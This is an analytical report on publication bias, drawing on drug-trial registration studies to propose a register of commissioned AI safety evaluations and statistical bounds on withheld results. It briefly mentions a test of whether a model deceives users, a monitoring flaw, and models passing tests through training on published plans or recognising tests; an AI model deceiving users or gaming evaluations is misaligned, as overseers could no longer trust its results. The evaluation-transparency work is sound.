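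In an update, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals had accurately reported all 15 positive trials. Of the 15 negative ones, they had accurately reported seven, or 47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs. Six negative trials never appeared. The other two appeared in a paper that pooled their results, handled dropouts with a method other than the primary one, and reported a significant benefit, which neither trial had found. Across the four drugs, publication exaggerated the benefit by 0.05 standard deviations, half as much as for the older drugs, and by almost nothing when Turner and colleagues counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

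Their list of the newer trials gives a registry number for 22 of the 30. All 22 were published in a journal in some form, while none of the six unpublished trials had a number. This would be expected if registration makes a trial's results harder to withhold. But the unregistered trials may have been older, and five of the six unpublished trials tested the same drug, so one company's habits could explain most of the pattern. Turner and colleagues think registration and the 2007 law probably played a major role in the improvement, though they accept that lawsuits and bad publicity might have had much the same effect.

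### Heart-disease trials before and after registration

Registration may also change what researchers report when they do publish. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease that the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) funded at more than $500,000 a year each. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered before publication, while all 25 later trials had. Of the earlier trials, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with two (8%) of the later ones.

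Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the main one. The researchers might have built their reports around that benefit if they had not already declared their main measure. Seven of the 30 papers on the earlier trials did not identify a main measure at all, and readers of the rest could not tell whether the researchers had chosen it before or after seeing the data.

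Many other things changed around 2000, as Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge. Routine heart care improved, which leaves a new treatment less room to help. The NHLBI was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out a few other explanations. Placebo comparisons were about equally common in both periods, and suppressing disappointing trials would have raised the success rate. But every early trial was unregistered and every later one was registered, so no analysis of these 55 trials can separate the effect of registration from the effect of time.

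Another doubt is that many of the registered trials were probably already under way when researchers declared the main measure, because 18 of the 25 had first received funding before ClinicalTrials.gov existed. Such a declaration can still bind researchers who have not seen the results, but it is weaker than a plan deposited before the first patient enrols. The study makes a plausible case that advance declaration removes false successes, but it gives a poor estimate of how many.

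### Overdue results and switched outcomes

A register lets anyone outside a company identify trials whose results are overdue, which they could not do without one. *Food and Drug Administration novel drug decisions in 2017* cites an investigation of more than 4,700 studies whose results should have been posted on ClinicalTrials.gov. Sponsors had posted results on time for 44.7% of the studies and had posted none for 32%, which leaves roughly a quarter with results posted late.

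The 2007 law has made a difference where companies had something to gain from a complete file. *Registration, publication, and outcome reporting among pivotal clinical trials* examined 165 trials that supported FDA approval of high-risk heart devices. Sponsors registered 50% of the trials that predated the law and 98% of those that followed it, and the share with posted results rose from 15% to 84%. However, these trials all supported successful applications, so they show little about how companies treat their failures.

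Weak enforcement may explain much of the shortfall. The FDA can fine a sponsor $14,724 per study per day, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*. Turner and colleagues noted in 2022 that more than $5 billion in such fines had built up uncollected. Some researchers have also avoided the deadline for posting results by purposely leaving completed trials marked "ongoing", according to earlier work cited in *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials*. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains that the law does not cover most of the half a million studies in the register, including observational studies and phase 1 drug trials.

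A registered plan also protects readers only if somebody compares it with the report. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) did this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. The team took the outcomes specified before each trial began from its protocol, if one was public, and otherwise from a registry, then looked for each outcome in the published paper. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the researchers disclosed the change.

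Fifty-eight of the 67 papers (87%) needed a correction. They correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the planned secondary ones. They also contained 365 new outcomes that the researchers had not declared as new, more than five per trial. A reader of the journals could have found these problems only by checking the original documents, which took between one and seven hours per trial.

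Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journals about all 58 papers, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter sent to them. Some editors said they had no space for all the planned outcomes, although the papers they published included new ones. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* made a better objection: plans can turn out to be wrong, and pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". The reporting standard that COMPare applied already lets researchers change a plan as long as they tell readers. But Goldacre and colleagues deliberately did not judge whether the switches altered any trial's conclusion, so the 87% measures departures from the rules, some of which may have been harmless.

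Results posted to a registry also need checking. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020) found at least one discrepancy between the registry entry and the journal article for 74% of the late-stage trials they examined (*Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*).

### What an AI entry would contain

Nobody seems to run a public register of commissioned AI evaluations. A useful entry in such a register would need at least eight fields, which the table fills in for an imaginary test of deception.

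| Field | Example entry | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Company A | Readers can't count one company's evaluations |
| Evaluator | Organisation B | Readers don't know whom to ask |
| Model or checkpoint | Checkpoint 14, before safety training | The developer can say that the result concerns a different version |
| Question | Does the model deceive users about its own actions? | A report on another subject can fill the gap |
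| Measures | Share of 200 test conversations that contain a false claim | The report can feature whichever measure went best |
| Start date, with expected end | 1 March to 21 March | A finished test can stay "under way" for years |
| Publication terms | Evaluator may publish; developer may redact security details | Readers can't tell who had the power to withhold the report |
| Outcome status | Finished, report withheld | Silence might mean delay, cancellation or a bad result |

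A checkpoint is a version of a model saved at some point in its training. The entry would have to identify the checkpoint precisely enough for someone to establish later how it relates to the version on sale. The developer should add the model's public name to the entry at launch.

The status field needs the most care, given how some medical researchers have used the word "ongoing". The register could automatically change an entry to "overdue" once its expected end date had passed, and require a reason for any extension. It should also distinguish a test the two sides cancelled before it began from one they stopped after three days of bad results. The publication terms would show which developers insist on approving reports. Those terms could no longer let a participant withdraw silently, as METR's pilot did, because the entry would remain.

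The developer and the evaluator should both confirm each entry. A developer might want to leave an evaluator off its list, and an evaluator sees only its own work, so it can't confirm that the list is complete. If each files separately, an omission by one shows up as a mismatch.

Registration of drug trials rose sharply when journals made it a condition of publication. Turner and colleagues report that the rate of registration rose 73% within five months in 2005. Journals can't impose this condition on most AI evaluations, which appear in system cards and on evaluators' own websites. Evaluators have some leverage because there are few of them. If METR, Apollo Research and the government institutes all refused to start work without a registry number, developers would have to register much of the most important testing. The arrangement would weaken as consultancies and other newcomers entered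 the business, because a developer could hire one that didn't require registration.

### Protecting an unreleased model

A register entry made before launch could tell rivals that a new model is coming and what worries its developer. A register can avoid most of this by locking the entry immediately but publishing the details later. The developer and the evaluator would deposit the full entry with the register's operator, and the public would at first see only a serial number, a date and perhaps a broad category such as "biology". The operator would publish the rest when the developer launched the model or after a set period, perhaps six months, whichever came first. Without the time limit, an entry about a model that the developer uses only internally might never be published.

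A developer that doesn't trust the operator with the full text could deposit a hash of it, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from the text. Changing even a comma produces a different string. When the developer later publishes the text, anyone can recalculate the string and confirm that the text has not changed since the deposit. The text should include some random characters, because otherwise a rival could guess likely entries, hash them and look for a match.

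A hash proves only that the published document existed on its stated date. A developer could deposit ten sealed plans, open the one that fits its best result and never mention the other nine. The register would therefore have to show how many sealed entries each developer had made and which ones the developer had not opened on time. If the register's operator holds the text, it can open every entry on the due date. This is safer for readers, but developers must trust the operator not to leak the plans.

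Even from a bare count, readers might guess that a launch is near if one company suddenly adds many entries. The operator could therefore publish the counts quarterly instead of daily. Readers would learn of each engagement a few months later, but the developer could not remove any entries in the meantime.

### Pre-registered studies of AI models

Researchers have begun to pre-register AI evaluations, mostly in academic work on models that anyone can use. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Before collecting data for each set of questions, the researchers put their predictions, the pass and fail criteria, the exact prompts and the scripts for judging the answers into one file. They kept the file under version control, which records changes, so that tampering would be visible. If they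 later found a flaw, they left the original file in place. Pre-registration protects readers best when outsiders also hold a copy, since the owner of a private archive can rewrite its history.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) addresses tests that researchers run before they register. P-hacking means trying analyses until one gives a statistically significant result, and researchers who process data with a language model can do it by changing the model or its settings. The paper proposes registering a plan for a model that does not exist yet. The researchers first tried 11 configurations on each of 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026 they deposited the datasets, configurations, rules for excluding answers and thresholds they would use, then ran the same protocol on six models released afterwards. They treated the first, Grok 4.20, as the confirmatory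 test and the other five as exploratory.

The date of a pre-registration matters as much as its content. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, pre-registered its analysis and lists its departures from the plan. It also states that the pre-registration was deposited before the manuscript was posted. That is a weaker assurance than a deposit before data collection, because researchers could have seen their data before finishing a manuscript.

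Reporting standards have started to cover pre-registration. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a framework for describing AI evaluations, includes questions on whether a test's developers publicly registered its design before they finished building it, and whether their plan gave the scope, the intended claims and the criteria for choosing or excluding tasks. This catches selection that happens while the test is being built, which a plan for running the test would miss. For example, a team that tries 500 questions on a model and keeps the 200 hardest for that model has largely determined its score before the official run.

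No developer or evaluator seems to have publicly pre-registered a commissioned safety evaluation of an unreleased model. In the academic studies, researchers wrote detailed plans for testing language models and followed them, but they had advantages that a commissioned evaluator may lack. They chose their own dates, didn't need permission to publish, and could use models that would remain available.

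### Obstacles to fixing a plan in advance

**Tests before registration.** If the duty to register begins with a signed contract, the register will miss results from earlier tests. For example, an evaluator might notice while checking its connection to a model that the model often gives deceptive answers, tell the developer, and then not get the contract. To cover such results, the duty would have to begin when an outside evaluator first gets access to an unreleased model. That would produce many trivial entries and could discourage developers from asking for informal advice, much as the SEC feared for preliminary ratings. It would still miss tests that developers run in-house.

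Registering a plan for the next model, as the p-hacking study did, helps with part of this problem. An evaluator that registers its plan before receiving a checkpoint can't have shaped the plan around that checkpoint's behaviour. But the developer already has the model, so if it knows the plan, it can run the tests privately and withdraw the evaluator's invitation if they go badly.

A drug does not change during a trial, but an AI developer may send an evaluator four checkpoints in three weeks. If the plan names only the first, the developer can dismiss a bad result as out of date. If the plan leaves the choice open, the report can use the checkpoint with the best score. A plan can settle this with a rule, for example that the last checkpoint received before launch provides the main result and that the report must also give the other checkpoints' scores. The p-hacking study used a similar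 rule when it made the first eligible model its confirmatory test. The evaluator also needs to know which checkpoint it is testing. In the physics study, software checked the model's identifier after each answer and stopped the run if it had changed. An evaluator that reaches an unreleased model through the developer's servers has to rely on the developer for that identifier.

Evaluators often have to repair a test while running it, for example because a practice network crashes or a task turns out to be impossible. As with a developer's corrections to a draft report, even justified repairs can bias the score if somebody looks for faults mainly in the tasks the model completed. Readers would therefore want to know who suggested looking for faults and whether that person had seen the scores.

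A log of amendments can record changes to a pre-registered plan. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) proposes a pre-registered workflow for comparing prediction models. The researchers applied it to their own work and logged 147 amendments, recording how they had verified each one. They also kept every negative result and halted four defective runs. This is admirably honest, but few readers will work through 147 amendments. An AI register would need a short summary that separated changes made before anyone saw results from those made afterwards.

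Some of the most useful findings come from unplanned exploration. A plan would probably not have named in advance the monitoring flaw that METR found at Anthropic. Evaluators should be free to look for such things and report them as exploratory. A plan for open-ended work can still specify how much time the team will spend, which systems it will examine and what it will publish if it finds nothing.

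Unlike a drug, an AI model can be changed in response to a published test plan. The developer can train it on similar tasks, and it may then pass without having become any safer. The plan could also end up in later models' training data, which might help them recognise the test.

The measures therefore need to be kept secret from the developer as well as from the public. The developer would know the subject and dates of the test, but the evaluator would deposit the tasks and scoring rules with the register's operator, who would keep them sealed until after the test. If the developer hosts the model, each set of tasks can be used only once, because the developer's servers receive every question. The evaluator would then need new tasks for each round, and writing good tasks about pathogens or hacking takes specialists a long time.

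### California's register of auditors

California has created an official AI register, but it lists auditors rather than individual audits. According to CIO Dive, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill that created it, AB 1405, in September 2026, together with SB 813, which deals with organisations that verify AI systems' compliance with state law.

The law, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), requires a state agency to open the register by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Each auditor must provide its name and contact details, the California laws under which it conducts audits, any accreditations, a description of its services in up to 500 words, and its standard procedure, from which it may redact trade secrets. The agency will publish this information. The public can report misconduct, and an auditor that breaks the rules can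 lose its registration.

The register would show whether an auditor exists and what methods it says it uses, but not which developers had hired it, when, or what it had found. If a developer hired three registered auditors and published one report, the register entries for all three would stay the same. Similarly, a list of licensed rating agencies would show nothing about the deals each agency had seen.

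The law does more to prevent leniency. Auditors must be independent of the companies they audit and may not review their own work, and their staff may not seek a job with the client during an audit. An auditor must also tell the client about any material gaps in the evidence or access it received. But the law doesn't require the auditor to give its report to anyone except the client, and doesn't require either of them to publish it.

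The definition of a covered audit is also narrow, including only assessments of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a new model could help someone make a pathogen would probably not qualify unless it was part of a compliance check. Much of the work that METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio do would probably not qualify either.

Record-keeping rules could still help expose selective release. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, and the agency can obtain information from an auditor when it investigates a complaint, so an investigator who suspected that a developer had withheld an audit would have records to look for. If California also required auditors to notify the agency of each engagement before it began, the agency would have a register of compliance audit engagements and could publish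 the entries at once or after a delay.

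## What each measure would show about the share withheld

An invented case shows how much readers could learn from each measure. Over two years, several AI developers commission 60 safety evaluations. They publish 36, of which 30 are favourable and six unfavourable, and leave 24 unpublished. These figures and the details added later are made up to illustrate the methods, so they don't indicate how often real developers withhold results.

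### How far a count narrows the answer

With no disclosure, readers see 36 reports, of which 17% are unfavourable. Treating 17% as the share for all commissioned evaluations requires assuming that any unpublished results resemble the published ones, which statisticians call "missing at random". Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that this assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. It is especially doubtful when the developer chooses what to publish.

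If a rule makes developers disclose every engagement, readers learn that 24 results are missing. If all 24 are favourable, the unfavourable share is 6 out of 60, or 10%. If all 24 are unfavourable, it is 30 out of 60, or 50%. Readers can't narrow this range without further assumptions. As Manski shows, its width equals the share of results that are missing, which here is 40%. More evaluations would not narrow it if the same share were missing, so with 600 evaluations and 240 missing, the range would still be 10% to 50%. But readers would know that the published 17% is near the bottom of the range.

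Readers could narrow the range if they knew why some reports were missing. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) applies this idea to a survey of HIV in Malawi. Some people's results were missing because of careless data collection, which had nothing to do with their HIV status, while others had refused to answer, perhaps because of their status. In the invented case, suppose developers had agreed before any testing to keep ten of the evaluations private whatever they showed. If those ten are otherwise typical, readers can set them aside. Of the remaining 50 evaluations, between six and 20 are unfavourable, or 12% to 40%.

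If a developer failed to disclose ten evaluations, readers would still see the same 50 and the same range. But if those ten were all unfavourable, the true share could be above 40%. A register would make such omissions less likely.

### Reading some of the hidden reports

A count doesn't show whether developers withhold bad results more often than good ones. To find out, somebody has to read some of the hidden reports. Suppose an inspector picks eight of the 24 at random and finds that five are unfavourable. At that rate, 15 of the 24 would be unfavourable. Adding the published results gives 21 unfavourable evaluations out of 60, or 35%, about twice the share among the published results alone.

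The inspector can then estimate how often developers publish each kind of result:

- favourable: 30 published out of 30 + 9, or 77%;
- unfavourable: 6 published out of 6 + 15, or 29%.

If developers had published the 21 unfavourable reports at the 77% rate, about 16 would be public instead of six. So roughly ten of the 24 missing reports are unpublished because of their results, and the other 14 for reasons that also keep favourable results private. This calculation assumes that nothing else made the unfavourable reports harder to publish. It would overstate selective release if, for example, those reports contained more dangerous detail or took longer to finish.

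A sample of eight reports gives only a rough estimate. The usual 95% confidence interval uses the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the chance of drawing each possible number of unfavourable reports from a short list. With equal allowance for error at each end, the interval runs from eight to 21 unfavourable reports among the 24, so the overall share is between 23% and 45%. *Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes* (Bartroff, Lorden and Wang, 2021) presents a method that makes such intervals as short as possible on average. Here it removes only one report from the top of the range, which lowers 45% to 43%.

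The publication rates are just as uncertain. At the low end of the wider interval, developers published 65% of favourable results and 43% of unfavourable ones. At the high end, they published 91% and 22%. The two rates can't be equal, because that would require exactly four of the 24 withheld reports to be unfavourable, and the inspector has already found five. But at the low end, the gap is small enough to have arisen by chance.

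Reading more reports would narrow the interval. If the inspector read 16 and found ten unfavourable, the estimate would still be 35%, but the interval would be 28% to 40%. In either case, the inspector must choose the reports at random, because the interval would be meaningless if developers chose them.

An inspector would also need authority to see confidential reports. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US public companies. They intend it to hold AI auditors to high standards, but a body with authority to see confidential reports could also sample the unpublished ones.

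### Measures missing from published reports

So far, the invented case has treated every published report as complete. Suppose each evaluator had also deposited a plan naming its main measure, and readers find that nine of the 30 favourable reports leave that measure out. Readers can't tell what the missing results were. If they were unfavourable in all nine cases, the estimated number of unfavourable evaluations rises from 21 to 30, or half the total. The estimated unfavourable share is therefore between 35% and 50%, before allowing for the small sample. Pre-registration makes the estimate less precise because it reveals that nine reports readers had taken to be complete were not.

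Medical statisticians can calculate how far such omissions might distort a combined result. Williamson and Gamble (2007), in *Application and investigation of a bound for outcome reporting bias*, adapted a formula for worst-case bias that Copas and Jackson had devised for unpublished trials. It requires the number of studies that measured an outcome without reporting it, which researchers often have to guess but could count if they had pre-registered plans. In a cancer example, five trials reported the outcome and four others probably left it out. The five trials combined showed a 30% reduction in the odds of death, which shrank to about 4% after the worst-case correction. In simulations, the formula usually overstated the bias, but with a few small trials it sometimes understated it substantially.

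### What statistics can add

Copas and Jackson's original formula gives the most that unpublished studies could bias an average. It suits a series of scores on one measure, such as 60 tests of hacking ability, better than a mixture of subjects. If all the tests are equally precise, the formula is

maximum bias = σ × φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) / p,

where p is the share of results published, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The bias reaches this maximum when developers publish exactly the best results and hide the rest. With 60% published, the maximum is 0.64 standard deviations. If hacking scores have a standard deviation of six percentage points, the published average could make the models look up to about four points safer than they are.

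*Nonparametric worst-case bounds for publication bias* (2024) re-examines Copas and Jackson's example, which combined 14 trials of steroids to help premature babies survive. The benefit becomes statistically doubtful if about nine other trials went unpublished. That is 40% of the total, the same share as in the invented case. The formula also assumes that less precise studies are no more likely to be published than precise ones. In *Copas-Jackson-type bounds for publication bias over a general class of selection models*, Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that this assumption can fail when publication depends on statistical significance, and they devised bounds that cover such cases.

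Researchers who use these bounds in medicine usually have to try several guesses at the number of missing studies, whereas disclosing engagements would supply that number. An older method, Rosenthal's fail-safe number (1979), calculates how many unpublished null results would be needed to overturn a finding. A reader of the 36 published reports could similarly calculate that 24 hidden unfavourable results would bring the unfavourable share to half, but would not know whether any existed. *Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis* notes that critics object to the fail-safe number partly because it varies greatly depending on how it is calculated.

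Repeating published tests can reveal some selection without access to the withheld reports. If nobody selects results, an original score and an exact repeat are equally likely to be the higher one. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, use this fact to estimate selection from systematic differences between originals and repeats. For experiments in economics and psychology, they estimated that statistically significant results were over 30 times more likely to be published than insignificant ones.

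The method gives only the ratio of publication rates, which in the invented case is 77 to 29, or about 2.7. If developers had commissioned 120 evaluations with the same mix of results and published the same 36, both rates would halve, but the ratio and the public record would stay the same. The method also works only if luck affects the scores. If a precise test shows that a model deceives users and the developer hides the result, repeating the published tests will only confirm their results.

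### What each measure identifies

| Source of information | What readers learn in the invented case | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Published reports alone | 17% of published results are unfavourable | Whether other results exist |
| Disclosure of engagements | 24 results are missing, so the overall share is 10% to 50% | What the missing results show, and whether the list is complete |
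| Register of engagements | The same range, from a list made before the results | What the missing results show |
| Pre-registered plans | Nine favourable reports omit their main measure | What that measure showed |
| Inspection of eight hidden reports | The share is about 35%, and the publication rates are about 77% and 29% | Why developers withheld each report |
| Repeats of published tests | The ratio of the publication rates, if luck affects the scores | How many results are missing |

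Disclosure and registration show how many engagements are hidden, and pre-registration shows selection within a report. None of them directly shows the difference in publication rates, although the pressure they create might lead developers to publish the missing results. An inspector could measure that difference most directly, but would need a complete list to sample from, which a register could provide.

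None of these sources covers evaluations that developers never commissioned, or informal tests that evaluators ran before signing a contract. If the developers in the invented case had considered commissioning another 20 evaluations but decided against it after bad in-house results, every figure in the table would be the same.

### Difficulties in practice

Suppose two of the five unfavourable reports that the inspector read were mixed, because the model's safeguards stopped ordinary users but not experts. If the inspector counts them as favourable, the estimate falls from 35% to 25%, and the publication rate for unfavourable results rises from 29% to 40%. Evaluators could limit disputes over how to classify mixed results by stating in their plans which results would count as unfavourable. The people sorting the reports should not know which ones developers had published.

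Sorting is harder when a report doesn't explain how much access the evaluator had, because a low danger score may mean little without that information. Staufer and colleagues gave the 20 reports they reviewed an average of 0.35 out of 2 for describing access and resources.

Small numbers also limit what can be inferred about any one company. If the 60 evaluations came from five developers, a sample of eight might include one report from some and none from others. A single secretive company could account for most of the missing reports and make the whole industry look worse. A neutral inspector would also be hard to find, since many of the people qualified to judge deception tests work for the few organisations that run them.

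A count of unpublished reports may include some that are only delayed. METR published a summary of its gpt-oss review on 23 October 2025, more than two months after OpenAI released the model, so a count in September would have listed the summary as missing. A fairer count would allow every evaluation the same period, perhaps six months from the end of testing, before classing it as unpublished. It should also record late publication separately, because some delays may be deliberate.

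Developers may also change their behaviour once a rule exists. Suppose that in the two years after a register opens, they commission 50 evaluations and publish 45, of which nine are unfavourable. The unfavourable share of all 50 would be between 18% and 28%, depending on the five unpublished results, which is below the earlier estimate of 35%. Developers may have made their models safer, or they may have stopped commissioning the evaluations most likely to go badly. The new figures also can't show how many results developers withheld before the register opened.

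Measuring the earlier rate would require old records. Researchers studying antidepressants had the FDA's files. AI evaluators presumably still have many of their own reports, and developers could waive confidentiality for a single anonymous count, though developers with more to hide would have less reason to agree.

### Yearly totals from evaluators

As an easier first step, each evaluator could publish yearly totals of the engagements it began, published, ended early, finished without publishing and still had under way. Evaluators would not have to name any developers. In the invented case, their combined totals would show that 24 of 60 engagements had produced no published report, which gives the same range of 10% to 50% as a disclosure rule.

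Evaluators could go further and publish how many of their results were unfavourable. If the total was 21, readers would know without an inspector that 35% of the results were unfavourable, and they could subtract the six published ones to find that 15 were hidden. Readers would have to trust how the evaluators sorted the results, but the developers would have no say in the sorting.

No evaluator seems to publish such totals. The closest figure is from May 2026, when the US agency NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed "more than 40" evaluations, including some of advanced models that remained unreleased. This running total covers work both before and after release. Readers would also need the number published or ended early to calculate what share is missing.

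The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* instead combines results from many models. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) puts the number at over 30 since November 2023. Pooling results lets the institute publish worrying findings without singling out a developer. But the number of models doesn't show how many engagements there were, because one model may have several evaluations and the institute can test open models without an invitation.

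METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes the evaluations and reviews that METR published, but doesn't give the number it began or abandoned. METR's website lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments, also without the number of engagements.

METR named the four companies that finished its 2026 pilot. If it had also published the number that began, readers would know whether any had left. But evaluators have a reason to hesitate over publishing such totals, because few companies develop such advanced models. If METR had said that five began and four finished, people would have speculated about the fifth, which would have joined on the promise that it could leave without public notice. Combining the totals of several evaluators would make the company harder to identify, provided that they counted joint projects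 only once.

Evaluators would have to commit to publishing totals before knowing them. If an evaluator reported withdrawals only in years when there were none, readers could infer from its silence in other years that a company had withdrawn. New contracts would also need to let evaluators publish the totals. Philanthropists could make yearly totals a condition of their grants to evaluators. Brundage and colleagues want them, along with AI companies, investors and insurers, to pay for public analysis of the quantity and quality of AI audits.
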